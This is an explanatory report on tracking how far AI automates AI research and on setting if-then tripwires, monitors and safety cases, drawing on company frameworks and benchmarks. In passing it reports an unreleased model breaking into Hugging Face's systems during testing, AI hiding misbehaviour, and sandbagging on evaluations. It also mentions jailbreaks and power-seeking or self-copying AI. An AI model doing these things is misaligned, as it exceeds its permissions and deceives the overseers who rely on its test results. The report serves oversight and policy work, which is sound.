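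Organisational data are the easiest for companies to assemble because they already keep most of them. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing staff or only that the company is training a bigger model. The distribution of compute helps distinguish the two, because automated research should increase the share used by AI agents inside the company. Lists of what AI may do without human approval are also easy to compile, though staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. The number of researchers is a poor early warning because a company might keep hiring until shortly before full automation. People can become more valuable as AI improves, until it can do the research without them.

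### The oversight gap

Several of these metrics matter even if AI progress never accelerates, because they help measure what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight means that people understand the research and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing code before it goes into a training run. A company's capacity for oversight includes its experts, their time and their monitoring tools, but a company in a hurry may not use all of it.

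Automation affects both how much oversight a company needs and how much it does. AI systems leave detailed logs, can help with reviews, and free researchers from routine work. They also produce far more output to check, some of it in forms people find hard to follow, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Suppose a company makes 1,000 code changes a week that need human review, and people review 800 of them. If AI triples the number of changes and better tools double the number people can review, the company reviews 1,600 out of 3,000. Oversight has doubled, but the gap has grown from 200 unreviewed changes a week to 1,400.

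The most worrying pattern is when AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while the rate of defects in its work also rises. A company can respond by restricting what AI may do without approval or by hiring more reviewers. Both are far less disruptive than a pause, so an indicator of the oversight gap can have a much lower trigger than one for an intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to automate because its success is harder to measure, especially if an AI system hides its misbehaviour. Separate evaluations and staff surveys for the two kinds of work would show whether AI is speeding up one more than the other.

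### Task lists and task lengths

All these figures depend on what counts as AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at a full list of the work. Economists use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, to study automation, but its task descriptions are too broad for this purpose. Epoch AI's list sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories. One task, for example, is watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong. Epoch AI's staff rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 for no use to 5 for work that AI does with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

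Such a list shows which parts of the job a new benchmark covers and which parts nobody is measuring. But the ratings are subjective, and counting the automated tasks doesn't show which ones would have to be automated for an intelligence explosion to begin. AI systems doing research might also not need to do some of the tasks human researchers do, such as writing memos for one another.

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and an AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, such as 50%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that the time horizon of leading systems has recently doubled about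 every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026 METR had found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours.

CSET thinks a high degree of research automation will probably require AI that can reliably do tasks that take several months. Five more doublings would raise the time horizon from 16 hours to about 500, or roughly three months of full-time work. Those doublings would take 20 months at the recent rate and 35 at the earlier one, a difference of 15 months in the time left to prepare.

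METR couldn't have observed most of that progress with the tests it had, because 16 hours was near the longest time horizon it could measure without new tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest using AI's completion of software projects lasting several weeks as a trigger, but that is well beyond METR's limit, so nobody could rely on it until someone built longer tests. Existing tests also leave out much of what makes research difficult. Epoch AI contrasts adapting a small language model with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear measure of success.

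### Testing research judgement

Choosing experiments well is one of the skills that coding tests miss. It is part of what researchers call "research taste", which also includes picking problems and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure the ability to design experiments and learn from them separately from coding ability.

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model, and kept them unpublished so that no model could train on them. The AI system under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every trial, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. They also recruited 24 human experts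 to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

The score is the chip time an expert needs to reach a result divided by the chip time a model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

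The best models' ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Yet the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models are getting much faster at reaching the experts' results, but are not improving on their own final results any faster than before. This would greatly benefit a company short of chips, but it is weaker evidence that AI will soon make discoveries that people couldn't.

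Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions to look for new ideas. They found none with an essential part missing from the existing literature, either among these or among the human experts' submissions. The tasks may simply reward combining known methods skilfully, so the finding doesn't show that AI lacks an ability the experts had.

Each task has a clear score that the researcher can check quickly, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, two models' ratios fell by half or more, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also noticed that the experts checked how much results varied by luck, while a leading model rarely repeated an experiment to do so. But a model's run cost far less than an expert's, so the models might do considerably better if testers spent as much on them.

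Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to see what it could mean for takeoff. The probability that better research judgement alone could sustain an accelerating feedback loop rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that judgement improves at the same rate in frontier research as on small tasks with one chip. But the result shows that research judgement is an indicator that could change decisions, and that testing it at a larger scale would be worth the cost.

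### How much research AI already leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The most direct published figure for AI use in practice is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

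Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate the work. AI ratings can cover far more work than people could read, and a company can repeat them every month. But a model may rate work by similar models too highly, and any change in the rating model or its instructions could look like a change in automation. Outsiders would want to see human ratings of a sample of the same work, and the share estimated when the method stays fixed.

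"Led" also means much more than writing code but much less than full automation, since people still supervised the work. Claude already wrote 80% of Anthropic's code in June, so a headline about code would have given a very different impression of how automated the company was.

The 26% doesn't measure the effect on the pace of progress either. If it stood for 26% of the hours that the work used to take, and Claude did that part instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In November an outside analysis found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). AI help with work that people still lead, additional staff and more chips could all have contributed to the difference between the two figures.

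A share also stops being informative near 100%, where Amdahl's law predicts the largest gains in speed. Planners who use this figure as an early warning therefore need a trigger well below 100%, and a second indicator that can keep rising after the share levels off.

### Why new data may not end the argument

At CSET's workshop, the experts who expected AI progress to accelerate and those who expected a plateau kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. In one picture, AI takes over more and more of the research, and its contribution grows from a 20% boost to a tenfold and then a thousandfold one. In another, automation spreads just as widely, but improvements become too hard to find and progress levels off. In a third, AI never automates some of the work, and that work limits everything else. In the last, people keep discovering that further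 progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

Sceptics and believers in a fast takeoff can each explain away evidence against their view. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while believers blamed poor software tools that they expected someone to fix soon. When AI automates more tasks, believers see momentum. Sceptics reply that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

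Planners can reduce this problem by asking both sides to say in advance what they expect to see. The indicators from CSET and Chan and colleagues suggest several observations on which the two sides should disagree:

| What to watch | Expected in a fast takeoff | Expected in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time AI takes to advance from engineering to running experiments, then to ideas and research strategy | Each step takes less time than the last | AI stalls at ideas or strategy |
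| What people do as AI takes over tasks | They have less and less to add | They keep finding new work that AI can't do |
| Results on vague tasks with no clear score | They catch up with results on tidy tasks | They stay far behind |
| Computing power needed for a fixed result | It falls faster and faster, even if chips for experiments grow no faster | It falls at a steady or slowing rate despite more AI labour |
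| How AI learns work outside AI research | It needs few examples and little trial and error | Each field needs new data and slow experiments |

The row on computing power comes closest to measuring the returns parameter r, which determines whether the feedback loop speeds up or slows down. To estimate r in a company that is automating its research, analysts would need records of human labour, AI labour and experimental compute alongside the gains in efficiency. Faster gains alone don't show that r is high enough to sustain acceleration, because moving from 20% to 60% automation speeds up research once even if returns are too low for the acceleration to continue. Gains that keep getting faster after the automated share has stopped rising would be stronger evidence.

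That evidence would come late. CSET also expects little information about AI's ability to set research strategy until shortly before full automation, and suggests tracking how quickly AI masters easier kinds of work as a partial substitute. In January 2026, CSET knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas or setting strategy. TasteVal now covers part of the work on ideas, but there is still no comparable test for strategy.

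The last row of the table concerns how quickly events inside an AI company would affect everyone else. An AI that automates AI research might still need a lot of data or slow physical experiments before it could do much in biology or manufacturing, so governments would have some time to respond after the automation had become obvious to the company. If the AI could learn new fields quickly, governments would have very little time.

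The frequency of measurement also matters. Sarma and colleagues say yearly assessments would be too slow if powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. If an indicator doubles every three months, as the TasteVal ratio has, the figure in a yearly report can be too low by a factor of sixteen before the next one appears.

### Who sees the data

Companies hold most of this information, and outsiders mostly see what companies choose to publish, which CSET describes as patchy. Some data cost money to collect, and some would help competitors. A company seeking investment may prefer figures that make its systems look impressive, while one that fears regulation may understate how much it has automated. Sarma and colleagues add that no company wants to be the only one to publish, so an industry agreement may have to come first, perhaps with a government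 as the go-between.

Outsiders can do some of the work. Chan and colleagues suggest that research organisations estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, and design standard surveys and time-tracking software. If every company used the same questions, the answers would be easier to compare.

For sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. They name AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share as good candidates for this kind of reporting. A regulator would also need compute data before it could cap the computing power used for research. Industry totals protect trade secrets but could hide one company accelerating while the others stand still, so the government itself needs figures for each company.

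CSET proposes a similar division, with detailed reports to government and general ones to the public. In the United States, companies could report voluntarily through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already works with them, or the government could require reports under laws such as the Defense Production Act. Some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, and CSET cautions that a strict legal requirement might lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to share. A list of indicators written into law could also soon become obsolete.

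Auditors inside a company can check its figures against the underlying records. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its key metrics. This access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. A government that wanted to act on such an assessment would need to see the unredacted version.

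The law required little of this in early 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but CSET notes that it may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. In January 2026 CSET concluded that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did little to reveal how far companies had automated their research. SB 53 does protect AI company employees who report dangers. Most older whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and secretly automating nearly all of a company's research might not be illegal.

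## Setting the tripwire and writing the response

Once planners have chosen an indicator, they have to decide which reading will change what a company does, and write this down in advance. The usual form is an if-then commitment, a promise or rule that if an AI model has capability X (the tripwire), the developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay deployment or development until it does.

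Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, and worked through an example in an introduction for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) then proposed six tripwires. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He argues that people can agree on an if-then commitment while disagreeing about how soon AI will become dangerous, because the safeguards are required only if the capability arrives. Someone who doubts it ever will expects to pay for little more than testing.

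### From a threat to a rule

Karnofsky's main example is the threat that an AI model could advise people on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make these weapons, and very few of those people want to. A model that could replace a human expert, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, would give that expertise to anyone who could use the model.

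The tripwire turns this worry into a testable capability. In Karnofsky's version, the person seeking advice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. These details determine when the commitment takes effect. A 50% threshold would mean developers could release much more capable models without new safeguards.

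The safeguards depend on how an attacker could get the advice. Users can often "jailbreak" a model by wording requests so that it breaks its rules. The developer must therefore release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined attacker from getting the advice. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can remove its refusals altogether, so the developer must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them.

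A developer that can't meet these conditions must not deploy the model or even keep a copy of it. It would probably have to pause development when it saw signs that the tripwire was near, to avoid producing a model it isn't allowed to keep.

A commitment about AI R&D automation needs the same parts, and Karnofsky's sketch provides most of them:

| Part | Weapons advice | AI R&D automation |
|---|---|---|
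| Threat | Many more people can make weapons of mass destruction | AI progress becomes so fast that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready |
| Tripwire | The model gives a beginner a substantial chance of success | AI does all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or progress becomes dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 |
| Test | Beginners use the model to attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty | AI attempts real research tasks, and the company tracks whether its models are improving faster |
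| Safeguards | Reliable refusals, and weights that terrorists can't steal | Weights that foreign intelligence services can't steal, a plan to detect and prevent AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, and government oversight |
| What stops without them | Release, storage and, near the tripwire, development | Development, including research that AI does inside the company |

The last row matters most for takeoff. A company can remove much of the danger from a model that can advise on weapons by keeping it from the public, but a model that can do AI research can speed up AI progress even if only the company uses it.

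### Choosing a good tripwire

Karnofsky wants every tripwire to meet five conditions. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause harm. Reducing the risk must require safeguards that are expensive or slow to prepare, because a company can adopt cheap ones as soon as the danger seems possible. The potential damage must be very large, and Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion. The description must be precise enough to guide the design of a test, and the capability must be one that could arrive fairly soon.

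The condition about damage accounts for how society would respond. AI could be very useful for fraud, for example, but Karnofsky expects banks to improve their defences after early incidents, before losses become enormous. That depends on AI improving slowly enough for banks to keep up, so a list of tripwires that is right for a slow takeoff may be too short for a fast one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has similar conditions. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities met these conditions in 2025: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not, although Karnofsky had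 proposed a tripwire for it.

Karnofsky also uses AI research as an early sign of what AI could do in other fields, such as robotics and surveillance. Developers have the strongest reasons to automate their own work, and AI experiments give quick results and need little physical labour. A single tripwire can therefore warn of several dangers. If-then commitments are less suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single capability marks where the harm begins.

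### How two companies define self-improvement

OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet its High standard for security.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI would recognise this from either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is several months of generational improvements, like the one from o1 to o3, each made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. At that pace, a new generation might take four weeks. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

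Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels in 2025. One was for AI that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other was for AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Karnofsky's tripwire has a similar cost condition, because an AI that does research at a hundred times the cost of a person would not speed up progress much.

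OpenAI's "a fifth of the time" is easier to check than Google DeepMind's "substantially", which could mean one and a half times the old pace or three times. But AI would probably reach Google DeepMind's levels before OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's automation level requires only that an AI match Google's teams, while OpenAI's leading indicator requires one that is better than people.

The companies also differed in how firmly they tied a response to a threshold. In the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind decided case by case which safeguards a threshold required. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had halted development, but could hardly tell whether Google DeepMind had broken its rule, because the rule allowed it to run more tests instead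 of pausing.

OpenAI's threshold has drawn criticism too. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that progress at five times the old pace for several months would equal about three years of normal progress before the lagging indicator triggered. Anthropic, by comparison, used a twofold acceleration. The critique adds that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months "several" means. The leading indicator could trigger earlier, but no accepted test exists for a superhuman research scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz had already called the original framework's Critical thresholds too high in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

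The critique proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. This rule is much clearer, but it also depends on tests that don't exist yet. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, which is more than four doublings beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure in mid-2026.

### Tests that come before the danger

The ideal test of the weapons tripwire would give beginners basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can replace the dangerous pathogen with a harmless one that is equally hard to work with, though this is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a chat, see where beginners need the most help, and turn those conversations into quick questions for the model. Most testers only ask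 the model questions about biology and chemistry.

These quick tests are much easier than coaching a beginner through the whole process. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't coach anyone. But once models pass all the tests, the company loses this evidence of safety and still doesn't know whether the models are dangerous.

Karnofsky therefore wants each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as hard as making the weapon. A model that passes might still fail in the real world, but nobody would have a harder test to show this, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it had crossed the tripwire. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in the United States set a precedent when it asked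 new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to learn how easily other countries might do it.

Developers can set a trigger below the dangerous level of capability, so that they respond before a model reaches it. METR's template for smaller developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, starts with cheap tests and has "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model gets such a score, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

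Any of these tests can understate what a model can do. A better prompt, further training or better tools may reveal abilities the testers missed, and people may invent such improvements months later. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, using the best tools available, and still treats each result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model might also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Where OpenAI can't prevent this, it plans to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Tests can also overstate ability if the answers have leaked into the model's training data.

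In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Underestimating a model can therefore delay the response and also lead a company to watch the model less closely.

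### False alarms and missed warnings

A low trigger catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary response, M the extra loss from failing to respond to a real danger, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. A response is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F/(F + M).

In the earlier example, the company loses 25 from restraint and 100 from a disaster. F is therefore 25 and M is 75, so the company should respond if the probability of danger is above 25%. If the loss from a disaster were 2,500, it should respond at anything above 1%. Waiting for proof is reasonable only if a false alarm is far worse than a missed danger.

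To see what this means for a test score, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that dangerous models usually score higher than safe ones, though not always. The last three columns show the total cost of each trigger, counting each false alarm as 1:

| Score that triggers a response | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 2 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 100 times as bad |
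|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 360 | 362 | 370 | 460 |
| 60 | 10 | 135 | 155 | 235 | 1,135 |
| 80 | 40 | 27 | 107 | 427 | 4,027 |

The test is the same in every row, but the best trigger falls from 80 to 40 as missed dangers become more serious. Two companies could therefore agree about the science and still set different tripwires. A company also bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while a catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so a company left to itself has a reason to set the trigger too high.

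A second test can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the company sends every model that scores 40 or more to a deep dive, which flags 95% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, the company misses about 6 dangerous models and has 18 false alarms, fewer of both than with a single test and a trigger of 80. However, 459 models have to wait for a deep dive, and a dangerous one may do harm in the meantime if work on it continues.

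The company can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch its most capable models during training and testing. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. A short pause disrupts little and is easy to reverse, so OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms, which it couldn't do if each one led to a pause of several months.

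OpenAI also acted on incomplete evidence about a whole model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It tightened security and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed OpenAI's response by 25 days.

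### How large the buffer must be

A tripwire has to come far enough before the danger to leave time to finish the response. It helps to measure this buffer in months of progress at the pace before AI began to speed up its own development.

Suppose the tripwire is B months of old-pace progress before the danger. If progress now runs at s times its old pace, the danger arrives B/s calendar months after a model crosses the tripwire. The company takes up to e months to detect the crossing, then R months to respond. It therefore needs

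B/s ≥ R + e, which means B ≥ s(R + e).

With a response time of six months and a detection time of up to four, a 12-month buffer has these results:

| Pace of progress | Buffer needed (months of old-pace progress) | Calendar time a 12-month buffer gives | Lead time left after detection | Is a 12-month buffer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 10 | 12 months | 8 months | Yes |
| Twice the old pace | 20 | 6 months | 2 months | No |
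| Four times the old pace | 40 | 3 months | None | No |

A 12-month buffer is too short if progress becomes more than 1.2 times as fast as before. At four times the old pace, the danger can arrive a month before the company notices that a model has crossed the tripwire.

The pace may also keep rising during the response. If it climbs smoothly from the old pace to four times that pace over the ten months, the company needs a buffer of about 22 months. A planner who used the pace on the first day would have calculated a buffer of 10 months. Planners should therefore set s to the average pace they expect until the response is complete, which is hard to estimate if the feedback loop is gaining strength.

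Planners need an even larger buffer if the tests understate what the model can do. If test results lag the model's actual ability by five months of progress at the old pace, adding those five months raises the three figures to 15, 25 and 45.

It may be easier to shorten the response than to move the tripwire. If a company tests often enough to detect a crossing within two months, and prepares its safeguards in advance so that it can put them in place within another month, a 12-month buffer is enough even at four times the old pace, because 4 × (2 + 1) = 12. Frequent tests alone would not be enough, because with a six-month response the company would need a 24-month buffer at that pace even if it detected the crossing immediately.

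By this rule, OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement comes much too late to start preparing. If "several months" means four, progress at five times the old pace with a six-month response would require a buffer of 50 months. Preparation therefore has to begin at the High level or earlier. OpenAI describes the High level as the point by which it must have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security, but the only measure it requires at that level is stronger security.

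The response also takes longer if nobody has written it in advance. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the Critical level and expected to update its framework before any model reached it. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on 18 August, even though the company had found that Astra might already have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold that day, pending a move to more secure systems.

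Planners can't use the rule to work out how many months separate a given tripwire from the danger. Nobody has a reliable estimate for AI R&D automation, so a cautious planner would use the low end of the plausible range.

### Who decides

In OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached a threshold. It considers test results together with other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

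Judgement is useful here because a fixed score can't account for flaws in the tests. But the decision-maker is also responsible for the company's revenue and its position against competitors. The quality of the decision also depends on the staff who gather the evidence, and in August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

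An outside body could make the decision instead, as the critique of OpenAI's red line proposes. According to the critique, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed external evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement. The Carnegie Endowment introduction also predicts that if-then commitments will need qualified outside auditors and eventually regulation. An outside body has less to gain from a lenient decision, but it needs access to the models and the company's data, and arranging that access can add to the detection time.

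A company and an outside evaluator could also share the power to trigger the response, so that either can start it but both must agree to end it. Suppose each detects 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they detect 96% of dangerous models and raise false alarms for 19% of safe ones. The improvement is much smaller if both rely on the same tests, because they then tend to miss the same models.

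### Permission that expires

Under most if-then commitments, work continues unless someone concludes that a model has crossed a tripwire, so it also continues when tests are inconclusive or late. A regulator or a company can reverse this default by having permission to train or use a model expire unless the developer shows that it is safe to continue.

The developer would do so with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would have to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

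*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that a system is safe. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer could also argue that its controls would stop the system from causing one, that the system can be trusted despite being able to cause one, or, for much more powerful AI, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

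Once a model crosses a tripwire, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its confidence in the safety of its models had so far come from the models' limitations. A developer that relies on this argument needs another one ready before the model reaches the tripwire. Evidence that controls work or that a model is trustworthy is much harder to produce than a low test score.

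OpenAI moved towards this kind of rule during 2026. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions.) *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

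*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a wider proposal that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where to set that threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

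A regulator that adopted such a rule would also have to decide how long each permission lasts. If progress became four times as fast, a three-month permission would cover as much progress as a year did before. Permission could instead expire after a fixed amount of progress, such as a set rise in test scores or a set fall in the computing power needed for a given result. Renewals would then become more frequent as progress accelerated, and the developer would have less time to write each new safety case.

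## Making commitments hold under competition

A company promises to stop at a tripwire before any of its models has reached it. By the time one does, investors have paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be only months behind. The company then has far more to lose by stopping than it did when it made the promise, and it can usually rewrite the promise.

A company that considers only its own interests will stop if

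A + H > S,

where S is the cost of stopping, A is what the company would lose by breaking its word (trust, staff and customers), and H is the share of the expected harm that would fall on the company itself. Suppose A is 20, H is 10 and S is 15 when the company makes the promise. It would keep its word. If the business then grows tenfold and S rises to 150, it would keep its word only if breaking it cost more than 140.

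Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rival countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty for breaking that promise may look large today but be trivial compared with what a country could gain once it has the technology. A country's aims can also change when new leaders take over or the same leaders come to want different things. Both difficulties apply to AI companies, especially near a tripwire for AI R&D automation, where a model may be worth more than everything the company sold before.

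### From a promise to pause to version 3

Anthropic (2023) published the first company scaling policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on US biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to pause scaling whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet comply with the safeguards they required. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

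Other companies followed in May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR (2025) compared the published policies and found that they set conditions for halting development. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

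The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic also loosened its own policy in stages. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive on its own to a "checkpoint" that only prompts more tests. It also began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. The same revision added a threshold for AI R&D. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what its ASL-3 security had to prevent, and eight days later it activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

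On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed the lower of its two AI R&D thresholds, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which removed that threshold. These were the main changes:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Use equally protective interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of similar or stronger models | No general duty to pause; delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |
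| AI R&D tripwires | AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher; AI that dramatically accelerates progress | AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Duty at those tripwires | A written case that the risks from misaligned AI are acceptable; at the higher one, also security against theft by states | Pursue goals in a published roadmap; the written case and the stronger security become recommendations for the whole industry |
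| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from high safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from lower safeguards and may raise them |
| Reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports when it deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months on overall risk, including from some models used only inside the company |

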